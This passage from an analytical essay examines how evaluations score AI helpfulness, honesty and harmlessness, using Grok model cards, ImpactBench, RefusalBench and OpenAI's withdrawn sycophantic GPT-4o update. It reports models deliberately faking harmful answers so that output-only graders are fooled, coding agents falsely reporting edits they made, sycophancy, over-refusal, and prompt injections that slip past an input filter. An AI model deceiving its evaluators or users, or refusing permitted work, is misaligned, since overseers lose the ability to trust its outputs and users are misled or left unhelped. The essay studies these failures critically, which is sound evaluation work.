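$T$ is the length of the answer, and $h_t^{+}$ and $h_t^{-}$ are the activations for the same answer under the honest and dishonest instructions. Training holds $g_t$ fixed when calculating each update, so the term pulls the activations in the honest direction. Huang and colleagues applied this term at six layers, with $\alpha = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, while training Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset.

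| Measure | SFT only | Ordinary DPO | DPO with honesty term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the dataset's preferred answer | Not tested | 86.91% | 88.25% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 23.99% | 29.89% | 30.89% |
| Perplexity of true statements | 7.96 | 16.29 | 20.21 |
| Perplexity of false statements | 17.38 | 60.46 | 84.97 |

They conclude that the method makes models more honest, helpful and harmless, but the evidence for helpfulness and harmlessness is a single combined score. GPT-4 judged 100 helpfulness items and 100 harmlessness items, and the win rate pools them, so a gain on one set could hide a loss on the other. The gain over ordinary DPO is also less than three answers in 200. In a direct comparison, the new model beat the DPO model more clearly, by 54.31% to 41.54%, but that result doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness either.

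The evidence on honesty is mixed. One percentage point on TruthfulQA is about eight questions. The new method gave true statements higher perplexity than ordinary DPO did, meaning that the model assigned them lower probability. It raised the perplexity of false statements proportionally more, so the ratio between the two rose from 3.7 to 4.2. Nobody counted false claims of inability before and after training, which would have been the most direct test.

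One sample shows what an improvement might look like. A user asks how hot water must be to kill rabbits instantly. The model trained with ordinary DPO replies that it doesn't think it "can answer that question", which is a doubtful excuse. The other model also withholds the temperature, but it expresses concern and asks why the user wants to do this, without making any claim about its abilities.

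Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why RLHF cannot improve honesty. They split an answer into its factual content $f$ and the rest, $\hat{y}$, such as "I cannot help". They then claim that the ideal result of RLHF leaves the probability of each $f$ exactly where it was. This holds only in a special case. RLHF maximises the reward $r$ minus a penalty, with strength $\tau$, for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The solution satisfies

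$$\pi^{*}(f) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(f) \sum_{\hat{y}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat{y} \mid f)\, e^{r(\hat{y}, f)/\tau}$$

The sum is larger for factual content that leads to better-rewarded answers. A reward that favours true content therefore makes that content more likely, while one that favours false excuses makes it less likely. So whether RLHF teaches a model to lie depends on what its raters reward. In the paper's experiment, ordinary DPO raised TruthfulQA accuracy by six points, which the paper acknowledges disagrees with its theory.

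### Answers that are wrong on purpose

A model can also protect the public by only appearing to comply. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2026) found that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is deliberately wrong or otherwise harmless in practice. The paper calls this strategic dishonesty.

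Papernotes, a site that summarises research papers, describes a test of more than 80 models. Each model was told in a system prompt that it could not be helpful, honest and harmless all at once when answering a harmful request. It could fake an answer, refuse or comply, and the prompt gave an example of each. The model reasoned in writing, picked one option and responded. Many leading models chose to fake an answer. Grok-3 faked answers close to 0% of the time, while Grok-3-mini and Grok-4, from the same developer, did so often.

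The researchers could not explain the differences. Type of training, use of reasoning and a general tendency to lie did not account for them. Across 41 models, capability was only weakly related to the choice to fake (a correlation of 0.21, p = 0.18), although more capable models produced more convincing fakes.

These results measure what models choose when lying is one of three options they are given. They don't measure how often models fake answers in ordinary use, where the rate could be much lower. But the Grok models differed greatly from each other, so an evaluator cannot assume that a model behaves like others in the same family.

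Panfilov and colleagues tested graders that see only a model's output, and all of them mistook fake harmful answers for real ones. A high attack success rate can therefore mean that a model is dangerous or that it is good at faking harmful answers.

Probes on the models' activations did better. Papernotes reports that they flagged at least 99.6% of fake answers from three open models and at most 4.8% of answers to ordinary requests, but the researchers had told the models to write those fakes. On maths problems with a harmful theme, where answers can be checked, the probes' average F1 score was 49.2 out of 100. F1 is low if a detector misses many cases or raises many false alarms. The score passed 75 only for large models. Steering one way along the probe's direction cut the share of deliberately wrong answers from about 52% to 5%, and steering the other way raised it to 96%. This is good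 evidence that the probe tracks something involved in producing those answers.

It is hard to know how well such detectors work on lies the model was not instructed to tell. Smith and Chughtai (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome, and argue that researchers still lack the clear examples needed to test detectors of it. A wrong answer to a chemistry question might be a lie, or the model might not know enough chemistry to answer correctly.

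### Whether a false answer to a dangerous request is a fault

There is a clear case for lying here. Someone who asks how to make a weapon has a weak claim to the truth, and a recipe that doesn't work protects everyone else. Most people would lie to a murderer who asked where a friend was hiding, although Immanuel Kant said they shouldn't. Unlike a refusal, a fake answer may also mislead attackers. Panfilov and colleagues found that it can act as a decoy, since attackers who think they have succeeded may stop trying or pursue the wrong goal.

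The main argument against giving a false answer is that a frank refusal gives the public most of the same protection without a lie. A model can also misjudge who is asking. A nurse who asks about lethal doses to prevent an overdose might get a false figure and trust it, whereas a refusal would at least send the nurse to another source. Deliberately flawed instructions may also injure someone in a way the model did not foresee. Papernotes reports that the researchers also warn that lying could spread to other domains and that developers might gain a false sense of security. Dishonesty did spread to other subjects in some of the training experiments, but not in others.

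I think the case against lying is stronger for a general assistant, mainly because it cannot reliably tell the nurse from the poisoner. But evaluators can score the answer without settling this. The honesty score should record that the model said something it took to be false, and the harmlessness score should record whether the answer gives real help to someone who wants to do harm. Whoever sets the weights and floors should decide whether a lie is acceptable in such cases. If evaluators excuse the lie within the honesty score, readers who disagree have no way to find it.

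| Answer to a dangerous request | Gives real help? | Honest? | Likely label from an output-only grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I won't help with that" | No | Yes | Safe |
| "I have no information on that" (false) | No | No | Safe |
| Instructions that deliberately fail | Usually not | No | Harmful |
| Instructions that work | Yes | Yes | Harmful |

The grader's label matches neither column. It treats the false excuse like the frank refusal, and the fake recipe like the real one.

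### Credit for not answering

Some scoring rules link honesty and harmlessness scores even when the model doesn't lie. TruthfulQA's truthfulness score, MASK and attack success rate all give full credit for not answering, so a model that frequently refuses scores better on all three.

Two hypothetical models each receive 100 factual questions, 100 harmful requests and 100 safe requests that look dangerous. The cautious model declines 60 of the factual questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right. The open model answers all 100 and gets 70 right. Every response counts as informative unless the model declines to answer.

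| Rule | Cautious model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful, with non-answers allowed | 90% | 70% |
| Truthful share × informative share | 36% | 70% |
| Both truthful and informative | 30% | 70% |
| Right when it answers | 75% | 70% |
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 90% |
| Safe requests answered | 40% | 95% |

An evaluator who published only the first and fifth rows would show the cautious model ahead on both truthfulness and harmlessness. The scores would be separate, but both would mostly measure how often the model declines to answer. The fourth row suggests that the cautious model is only slightly more reliable when it does answer.

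Pairing truthfulness with informativeness removes the credit for silence, provided that the evaluator counts the answers that are both. Multiplying the two shares, as Kashyap and colleagues do, removes only some of it. If a model declines a share $r$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of the rest right, then

$$\underbrace{\big(r + (1-r)a\big)(1-r)}_{\text{product of the shares}} = \underbrace{(1-r)\,a}_{\text{share that are both}} + \; r(1-r)(1-a)$$

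The last term is a bonus for declining. A model that answers everything and is right 20% of the time scores 20% under either rule. If it declines 37.5% of the questions at random, the product rises to 31.25%, although the share of answers that are both truthful and informative falls to 12.5%. Declining at random can raise the product for any model that is right less than half the time. It lowers the product for more accurate models, which is why the cautious model still loses by a wide margin in the table.

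Kashyap and colleagues also measure harmlessness only by the share of unsafe answers, without testing over-refusal. A model that refused everything and won no comparisons on helpfulness would score 0 on all three measures, and its average of 0 would beat the −3.13 they report for H³Fusion before training. In their results, tuning H³Fusion on honesty data lowered its unsafe share from 42.00% to 3.20%, but also lowered its win rate from 13.79% to 6.80%. The model may have become safer mainly by saying less, although this can't be confirmed from the scores alone.

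### Safety and over-refusal

Some real models resemble the cautious one. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline a question when the documents they are given are too flawed to answer it. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases where it should have declined, but wrongly declined more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. No leading model scored above 80% on both declining and answering correctly. These results show that caution can produce a misleadingly good score. They don't show that safety training causes over-refusal, because the benchmark tests faulty documents rather than dangerous requests.

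The link between safety and over-refusal varies. Both rose in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of Claude Sonnet 5, but Janiak and colleagues used DPO to make a Llama model much safer with hardly any extra refusals of safe requests.

Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic argue in *RefusalBench*, which is unrelated to the other benchmark of that name, that refusal rates alone misrank models on biology research. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts that keep the task's framing the same but vary the biological risk from benign to borderline to dual-use (useful for both research and harm). A model that reacts to risk should refuse more often as the risk rises, while one that reacts to alarming vocabulary may refuse all three. They also included 15 prompts that every model should refuse, to show whether a low refusal rate comes from good judgement or a lack of caution.

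Even when evaluators measure over-refusal separately, the rate depends on what they count as a refusal. The table compares the rules in *WildGuard* (2024), a moderation tool; *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of false refusals; and *Which Words a Model Fears*.

| Response | *WildGuard* | *Refuse without Refusal* | *Which Words a Model Fears* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, with a warning | Not a refusal | Refusal | Not a refusal |
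| Says no, then answers anyway | Not a refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Steers to something else without answering | Refusal | Refusal | Not a refusal unless it says no |

Suppose a model gets 100 safe requests. It answers 40 plainly, answers 30 with a warning, says no to 20 but then answers them anyway, and steers away from 10 without saying so. Its over-refusal rate would be 10% if only unanswered requests counted as refusals, 60% if everything except a plain answer counted, and 20% if only the requests it said no to counted.

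The middle row matters most for harmful requests. A response that refuses and then gives the dangerous details counts as a refusal under two of the three rules, but it is still harmful. *Which Words a Model Fears* addresses this with a second classifier that judges whether the response itself is harmful. *WildGuard* has the opposite problem with fake answers, because it counts an incorrect attempt as compliance whether or not anyone could use it.

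Separate scores help only if each test measures its own property. A harmlessness test has to measure what an answer enables someone to do, and an honesty test has to include dangerous requests and check whether the reasons given for not answering are true. Otherwise, a developer could replace every frank refusal with a false claim of ignorance without changing either score.

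## What separate scores show across released models

Experiments can show that a tradeoff is possible, but people choose between released models. Developers usually publish a model or system card with each release, giving a separate result for each test. xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, has tested several of its Grok models for lying, sycophancy and harmful compliance, so its cards show how all three changed between releases.

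### Grok 4.1

xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025 after a two-week trial on live traffic. According to the announcement, xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), people preferred it to the previous production model in 64.78% of blind comparisons. On LMArena, a public site where people vote between answers, the new model ranked first and Grok 4 ranked 33rd. Grok 4.1 also made fewer factual errors. VentureBeat reports that the hallucination rate, the average share of an answer's claims that contain an error, fell from 12.09% to 4.22%.

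xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports less favorable results. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Grok 4 lied 43% of the time. Grok 4.1 lied 49% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 46% when it did not. Its sycophancy score was 0.19 with reasoning and 0.23 without, up from 0.07 for Grok 4.

These figures use different baselines, which could explain why the model seems to become more truthful and less honest. xAI compared its lying and sycophancy scores with those of Grok 4, and its hallucination scores with those of Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, with reasoning turned off. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) has the figures needed for a like-for-like comparison. Lower is better in every row.

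| Measure, without reasoning | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 12.09% | 4.22% |
| Lies on MASK | 63% | 46% |
| Sycophancy | 13% | 23% |
| Malicious agent tasks accepted (AgentHarm) | 10% | 4% |

Compared with the same predecessor, truthfulness and honesty both improved, and only sycophancy got worse. Neither the announcement nor the model card gives a hallucination rate for Grok 4, so they don't show whether truthfulness and honesty diverged between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1.

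The sycophancy test asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. For example, it asks for the missing element in sodium bicarbonate and suggests nitrogen. The score is the relative drop in accuracy that the suggestion causes. A model that normally gets 90% of the questions right would get about 78% right after wrong suggestions if it had Grok 4 Fast's score, and about 69% if it had Grok 4.1's.

Converting the first three rows so that higher is better and averaging them gives 70.6 for Grok 4 Fast and 75.6 for Grok 4.1. A developer who reported that average as "honesty" would have announced a clear improvement and hidden that the model had become much easier to talk into a wrong answer. xAI does not say how many sycophancy questions it used, so the sampling error is unknown.

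The comparison with Grok 4 is a better test of whether preference votes reveal these problems. They did not, since the model rose 32 places on LMArena even though its sycophancy more than doubled. The evidence that the model lies more is weaker. With 1,000 MASK questions, the sampling error on the difference between two models is about 4.4 points either way, so the six-point rise with reasoning is probably real, but the three-point rise without reasoning could be noise.

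The wording of the system prompt could change the lying rate by more than either rise. When xAI added a short instruction to answer truthfully, Grok 4 Fast's lying rate fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning and from 63% to 54% without. If Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 were tested with different honesty instructions, that alone could explain the gap between them.

### The Grok models of 2026

In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a lying rate of 27%, again compared with 43% for Grok 4. But xAI had switched to "a modified version" of MASK without explaining the changes. The 43% matches Grok 4's result on the original test, so xAI may have reused that figure instead of running Grok 4 on the modified version. The table of lying rates also omits Grok 4.1, the model that Grok 4.20 replaced.

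Other results from the two cards show a tradeoff within harmlessness. The first three Grok 4.1 figures are for the version that reasons before answering.

| Measure (lower is better) | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered | 7% | 0% |
| Malicious agent tasks accepted (AgentHarm) | 14% | 30% |
| Attacks that hijack the agent (AgentDojo) | 5% | 33% |
| Misuse when the system prompt encourages it | 20% | 32% |
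| User delusions validated | 8% | 2% |

A developer who tested only chat requests would have concluded that the new model was safer, but it was much easier to misuse as an agent that takes actions with software tools.

xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 may lie less because it follows instructions better, and gives the same reason for its greater vulnerability to malicious system prompts. If both explanations are right, one change improved honesty and damaged harmlessness. That would be the kind of tradeoff that separate scores are supposed to reveal, but xAI does not report a test of either explanation.

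SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a lying rate of 0.67%, but on another new test, MASK-Rectified, which does not count obvious role-play as lying. The change is reasonable, since an actor playing a dishonest salesman is not deceiving anyone, but it means that the fall from 27% to 0.67% does not measure an improvement in honesty. SpaceXAI would have had to run one model on both versions to make the two rates comparable. The sycophancy test changed too, so the new score of 0.01% is not comparable with Grok 4.20's 4%.

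Another test of the same model, FalseClaimBench, is much less reassuring. It checks whether a coding agent made the edits and ran the commands it says it did. Only 84% of Grok 4.5's reports were entirely true. Some of the false ones may be mistakes rather than lies, but a programmer who had read only the 0.67% figure would not expect so many. Grok 4.5 still did better than the two competitors tested, Claude Opus 4.8 (59%) and GLM 5.2 (38%).

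The next release allows the cleanest comparison in the series because SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives results for both models on the same tests.

| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks (CursorBench) | 66.7% | 69.9% | Better |
| Lies on MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | 1.90% | Worse |
| Hallucination | 0.98% | 1.7% | Worse |
| Harmful requests answered | 1.10% | 0.93% | Better |
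| Standard jailbreaks that succeed | 0.73% | 0.04% | Better |
| StrongREJECT requests answered | 1.5% | 3.9% | Worse |
| Benign cybersecurity requests refused | 0.0% | 0.0% | Same |

The equal-weight average rises from 88.3 to 89.0 when helpfulness is measured by the coding score, honesty by the lying rate and harmlessness by the share of harmful requests answered. The lying rate nearly triples, but it starts so low that a three-point gain in coding easily outweighs the increase.

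An extra 12 lies per 1,000 high-pressure questions may not matter to someone who wants help with a website, but it could matter to a bank. The rise of 1.2 percentage points is also close to the sampling error on the difference, which is about one point if MASK-Rectified has 1,000 questions, as the original does. SpaceXAI corrected the MASK result five days after publishing the card, so the figures are open to some doubt.

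The Grok 4.6 card does not include FalseClaimBench, so a buyer cannot tell whether the newer model's reports about its own work are more or less reliable than the older model's.

### Ten models on the same tests

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) compared ten models on how they treat their users. They turned 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 yes-or-no criteria, some describing helpful behaviour, such as asking questions that guide a student's reasoning, and others harmful behaviour, such as undermining a user's other relationships. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether each behaviour occurred.

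The last column gives each benchmark equal weight. The other two weight every conversation equally, so benchmarks with more criteria count for more.

| Model | Helpful behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided | Harm avoided, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% | 55.9% |
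| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8% | 50.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 38.7% | 32.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7% | 39.5% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% | 25.8% |

The models' scores span 38.6 points for avoiding harm but only 15.9 for being helpful. Noise in the judge's verdicts explains little of this difference. When Luna judged the same conversations repeatedly, two verdicts agreed 83.3% of the time on a helpful behaviour and 93.3% of the time on a harmful one. Random errors that large would shrink the helpfulness range by about 18% and the harm-avoidance range by about 7%, so without them harm avoidance would still vary about twice as much as helpfulness.

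Changing how much each benchmark counted did not affect the order for helpfulness, but for avoiding harm it moved Luna from second to fourth and Sonnet from fourth to second. Terra stayed first and DeepSeek last.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also publish an "AI Nutrition Label", which shows an overall grade above the component grades. Luna and Sonnet look about tied overall, at 0.71 and 0.69. Luna does better on toxicity (B+ against C), unsafe advice (B against C+) and financial and legal harm (B− against C). Sonnet does better on sycophancy (B against B−), sexual and intimate behaviour (A against B) and bias (B against B−). A parent and a financial company might therefore choose different models. The label gives both a quick summary along with the component grades they need to choose.

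These ImpactBench results are not equivalent to HHH scores. In one conversation, a student under deadline pressure asked Sonnet for a thesis and outline, but Sonnet ended up writing the whole essay, "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations. A judge comparing answers for helpfulness might reward the essay, but ImpactBench counts it as a failure because the student did none of the thinking. The benchmark covers honesty only through particular behaviours, such as hallucination and sycophancy.

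The conversations were also deliberate stress tests, so the failure rates do not measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Luna's verdicts matched the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases that several experts reviewed. But Luna is itself one of the two highest-scoring models, and the other comes from the same family, so any bias toward its own style would inflate their lead.

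### Whether good scores go together

A single score would be nearly enough if models that did well on one property always did well on the others. ImpactBench provides some evidence of this pattern. Across its ten models, the rank correlation between helpful behaviour and avoiding harm was 0.94. In 41 of the 45 pairs, one model was ahead on both totals, so no weighting of the two could reverse the order.

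All four exceptions are between models with similar scores, the ones a buyer is most likely to be choosing between. Opus 5 was one point more helpful than Grok 4.6 but 4.5 points worse at avoiding harm. Among the five highest-scoring models, the correlation falls to 0.70.

Correlations with general capability depend even more on which models are included. SpaceXAI lists ratings for four of the ImpactBench models on GDPval-AA, a test of office work that the firm Artificial Analysis runs.

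| Model | Office-work rating | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1849 | 59.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1753 | 64.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1601 | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1578 | 68.4% |

The most capable of the four models avoided harm least often, and the rank correlation between capability and harm avoidance is −0.8. Adding GLM-5.2, which was rated 1514 in an earlier set of results and avoided harm only 39.5% of the time, changes the correlation to 0.1. Five models are too few to establish a general relationship, but they show how adding one model that scores low on both measures can make capability and safety look less opposed.

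The best evidence on honesty is still Ren and colleagues' study of 27 models, in which accuracy and honesty tended to move in opposite directions as training computation grew.

Models with similar total scores can also differ on individual benchmarks. ImpactBench compares the models' ranking on each benchmark with their ranking on the remaining benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73 for helpful behaviour, but the values ranged from −0.57, for a set of financial criteria, to 0.98. GLM-5.2 ranked ninth of ten on helpful behaviour overall but first on supporting creativity, so someone choosing a model for writers would learn little from the total.

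### Comparisons between laboratories

SpaceXAI also tested some competitors' models. The cybersecurity test contains harmful and dual-use requests that SpaceXAI thinks a model should refuse, along with benign ones that it should answer. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Model | Hallucination | Harmful or dual-use requests answered | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.7% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
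| Grok 4.5 | 0.98% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1% | 25.0% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.4% | 22.8% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 hallucinated less than Opus 4.8 but answered slightly more of the requests it was supposed to refuse, so it did better on truthfulness and worse on harmlessness. It also refused more benign requests, which shows that a model can do worse than another on both harmful compliance and over-refusal. The two do not always trade off, though they did for Claude Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's comparison of five Claude models.

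SpaceXAI has an interest in the result, wrote both tests and has not published them. Its definition of harm may also favour Grok. Another developer might deliberately allow some of the dual-use requests because security professionals need the answers, and that policy would count as a failure on the test.

Independent testing on public benchmarks avoids some of these problems. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) tested 24 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on five safety benchmarks. Before the tests, the team checked what developers and benchmark creators had already published, and found full, current evaluations for only 17 of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark. No model had all five, so a buyer who wanted separate scores for several models usually could not have found them.

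HELM Safety uses five benchmarks to cover six kinds of risk, including violence, fraud and discrimination, but nearly all of it concerns harmlessness. Deception is one of the six, but the benchmarks for it use prompts that try to elicit harmful output and score how harmful the response is. They do not check whether the model contradicts its own beliefs, so a model could do well on all five and still lie to its users. One benchmark, XSTest, can detect over-refusal because it includes safe prompts as well as unsafe ones.

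### Why releases cannot show what caused a change

The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that the push for emotional intelligence may have made Grok 4.1 more eager to please. This is plausible, since a model trained to be warm might learn to agree with users because agreement seems warm. But the published scores cannot confirm it, because xAI changed several things at once. It trained the model for style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, used other AI models to supply the rewards, and added training against both lying and sycophancy.

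Suppose a release includes $J$ changes, and $\tau_{kj}$ is the effect of change $j$ on property $k$. Ignoring interactions between the changes, the total effect is

$$\Delta Q_k = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \tau_{kj}$$

The cards give only the total for each property. If sycophancy rises by 12 points, emotional training might have added all 12, or it might have added 20 while the training against sycophancy removed 8. A new style of answering could also have caused the whole rise. To find out, xAI would have to train two copies of the model that differ only in the emotional training, then run the same tests on both.

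Later releases are no easier to interpret. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, 2026) reports that the September 2026 model has a larger base model, a longer run of reinforcement learning and a harder mix of tasks than Grok 4.6, so any difference between the two could come from one of these changes or a combination.

Correlations across models can also hide tradeoffs. Suppose a well-funded laboratory has a model that scores 75 on helpfulness and 65 on harmlessness, and a poorer one has a model that scores 62 and 40. If extra safety training lowers each model's helpfulness by two points and raises its harmlessness by five, the new scores are 73 and 70 for the first and 60 and 45 for the second. Across all four versions, the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness is 0.94 because the richer laboratory's models score higher on both, even though the training traded one for the other in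 both laboratories. A buyer can infer from this correlation that models that score well on one measure tend to score well on the other, but a developer can't use it to predict the effect of the next round of safety training.

The Grok cards contain one controlled comparison. When xAI instructed Grok 4 Fast to answer truthfully, its lying rate fell from 47% to 21%. The model and the questions stayed the same, so the instruction probably caused the drop. But xAI published only the lying rate for that experiment, so we can't tell whether the gain in honesty came with worse sycophancy or refusal scores.

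## When separate reporting changes a deployment decision

An average can hide a tradeoff without doing any harm, because someone who saw the separate scores might still choose the same model. For the separate scores to change the choice, four conditions must hold:

1. No candidate dominates the others.
2. The deployer has a floor, or a set of weights, unlike those in the bundled score.
3. The gap between two models, or between a model and the floor, is larger than the measurement error.
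4. The deployer can do something else, such as pick another model, delay the launch, add a safeguard or give the model a narrower job.

Deploying no model is also an option. It produces no lies or harm, but also no help, so even a model that beats every other model does not beat this option on all three measures. A minimum score for honesty or harmlessness can therefore rule out even the best model available.

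### Three models and two uses

Suppose a health charity wants a model for its medical information line, and a school wants one to tutor children. Both are considering the same three models. Each model is tested on 400 items per property and scored from 0 to 100. The scores below are invented.

| | Helpful | Honest | Harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 95 | 70 | 93 | 86.0 |
| Model G | 78 | 88 | 80 | 82.0 |
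| Model H | 64 | 82 | 98 | 81.3 |

The charity and the school both choose model F if they see only the averages. With the separate scores, each can set its own minimum for each measure and choose the most helpful model that meets them all.

| Use | Honesty floor | Harmlessness floor | Models that pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical line | 80 | 75 | G, H | G |
| Children's tutor | 65 | 85 | F, H | F |

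The separate scores change the charity's choice. The school would still choose F, but if F became unavailable, it should fall back on H rather than G, which has the second-highest average but fails the harmlessness floor. If the school raised that floor to 96, H would become its first choice, although it scores 31 points lower than F on helpfulness.

Weights can have the same effect as floors. If the charity gives honesty 60% of the weight and the other two properties 20% each, G leads F by 84.4 to 79.6. The value of the separate scores to a deployer is the difference in worth, $u$, between the model chosen with them and the model chosen from the average alone:

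$$V = u(m_{\text{separate}}) - u(m_{\text{average}})$$

For the charity, $V$ is 4.8 points on its own scale. For the school with its original floors, it is zero.

The charity's decision would also stay the same if any of the four conditions failed. If a new model scored 96, 90 and 99, it would have the highest average and pass every floor, so the charity could choose by the average alone. If the charity accepted an honesty floor of 65, it would keep F.

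If the honesty test had only 50 items, the sampling error would be about 13 points for F and 9 for G. F's true score might be above the floor of 80 and G's below it, so the charity should run more tests before switching. If F were the only model available, the honesty score could affect only how or when the charity used it. The charity might limit F to booking appointments or delay the launch.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

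In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before launch.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
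| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | None |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone justified holding back the update. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

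OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

Two of the four conditions clearly held. The previous version was available, and the change was large enough for people to notice within days. But no release test measured sycophancy, so there was no sycophancy score for an average to hide. The case shows that a bad release can get through because a measure is missing, which is a slightly different failure from a misleading average. OpenAI reversed the decision after monitoring early use and reading user feedback, not after looking at separate scores.

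A sycophancy score might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases. Some of the expert testers were more concerned about tone and style, so nobody had specifically objected to sycophancy. Without a set limit for blocking the release, OpenAI could have let the good user data outweigh a poor score, just as it did with the testers' doubts.

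OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to block launches on the basis of imperfect measures or human judgement, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early and publish known limitations with each update. The changes are sensible, but OpenAI announced them only days after the withdrawal, so the account can't show whether they have since stopped a release.

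### Release limits on one property

A company can commit itself in advance by publishing minimum standards that every model must meet. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 20, 2025) sets two. A model should lie on less than half of the questions in MASK, and it should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

The next three releases with published MASK results give a mixed picture.

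| Model | Lying rate on MASK | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning (September 2025) | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning (November 2025) | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | Yes |

xAI released all of them. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) came out six days after the framework. Its reason for accepting a rate of 71.9% is that the model is for programming and xAI did not expect wide use as a general assistant. That would be a good reason if xAI had limited the model to programming. But the same card acknowledges that people can use it as a general chat model, and gives this as the reason for running most of the usual safety tests.

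The card also describes a possible tradeoff between harmlessness and honesty. Grok Code Fast 1 answered none of the harmful chat requests in xAI's main test. xAI suggests that its safety training may partly explain the model's lying, because it teaches the model to answer everything except requests with a clear intent to do something prohibited. Requests to mislead someone often would not show such intent. xAI did not report results for a version without this training, so the explanation is only a guess. If it is right, someone who looked only at refusals would have seen a perfect score and missed that the same training made the model lie more.

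xAI advised developers using Grok 4 Fast to turn reasoning on and add an instruction to be honest if they need truthful answers. This advice is the closest thing to a safeguard made in response to a MASK score, but xAI left it to developers to follow and didn't include such an instruction in its own deployed system prompt. Even with the instruction, the version without reasoning lied 54% of the time, still over the limit.

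Grok 4.1's pass is also uncertain. With 1,000 questions, the 95% upper confidence bound on a lying rate of 49% is about 51.6%, so the version with reasoning would fail the stricter check that Lonkar recommends. Grok 4.1's sycophancy had more than doubled since Grok 4, but xAI had set no limit on it.

How well Grok 4.1's input filter blocks requests for dangerous knowledge depends heavily on how they are phrased. xAI reports that the filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones. When the questions included a prompt injection, text designed to get past the filter, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones. The framework doesn't specify whether its dangerous-knowledge limit of one in 20 covers such attacks. The model might still refuse some of the questions that the filter misses, so these figures don't prove that it breached the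 limit.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which followed in December, kept both limits. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, has no numerical limit on MASK. It makes acceptable risk a condition of release and leaves the final decision to an overall judgement of the evidence. xAI may reduce a risk by offering some features only to trusted users or by adding controls for certain types of customer.

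There are reasonable arguments for dropping the old 50% limit. It was lax to begin with, and xAI had already moved to a modified version of MASK, on which Grok 4.20 lied 27% of the time. But outsiders can't check an overall judgement the way they could check whether a model met the old limit. There seems to be no public record of the MASK limit stopping or delaying a release.

### Safety checks before usefulness

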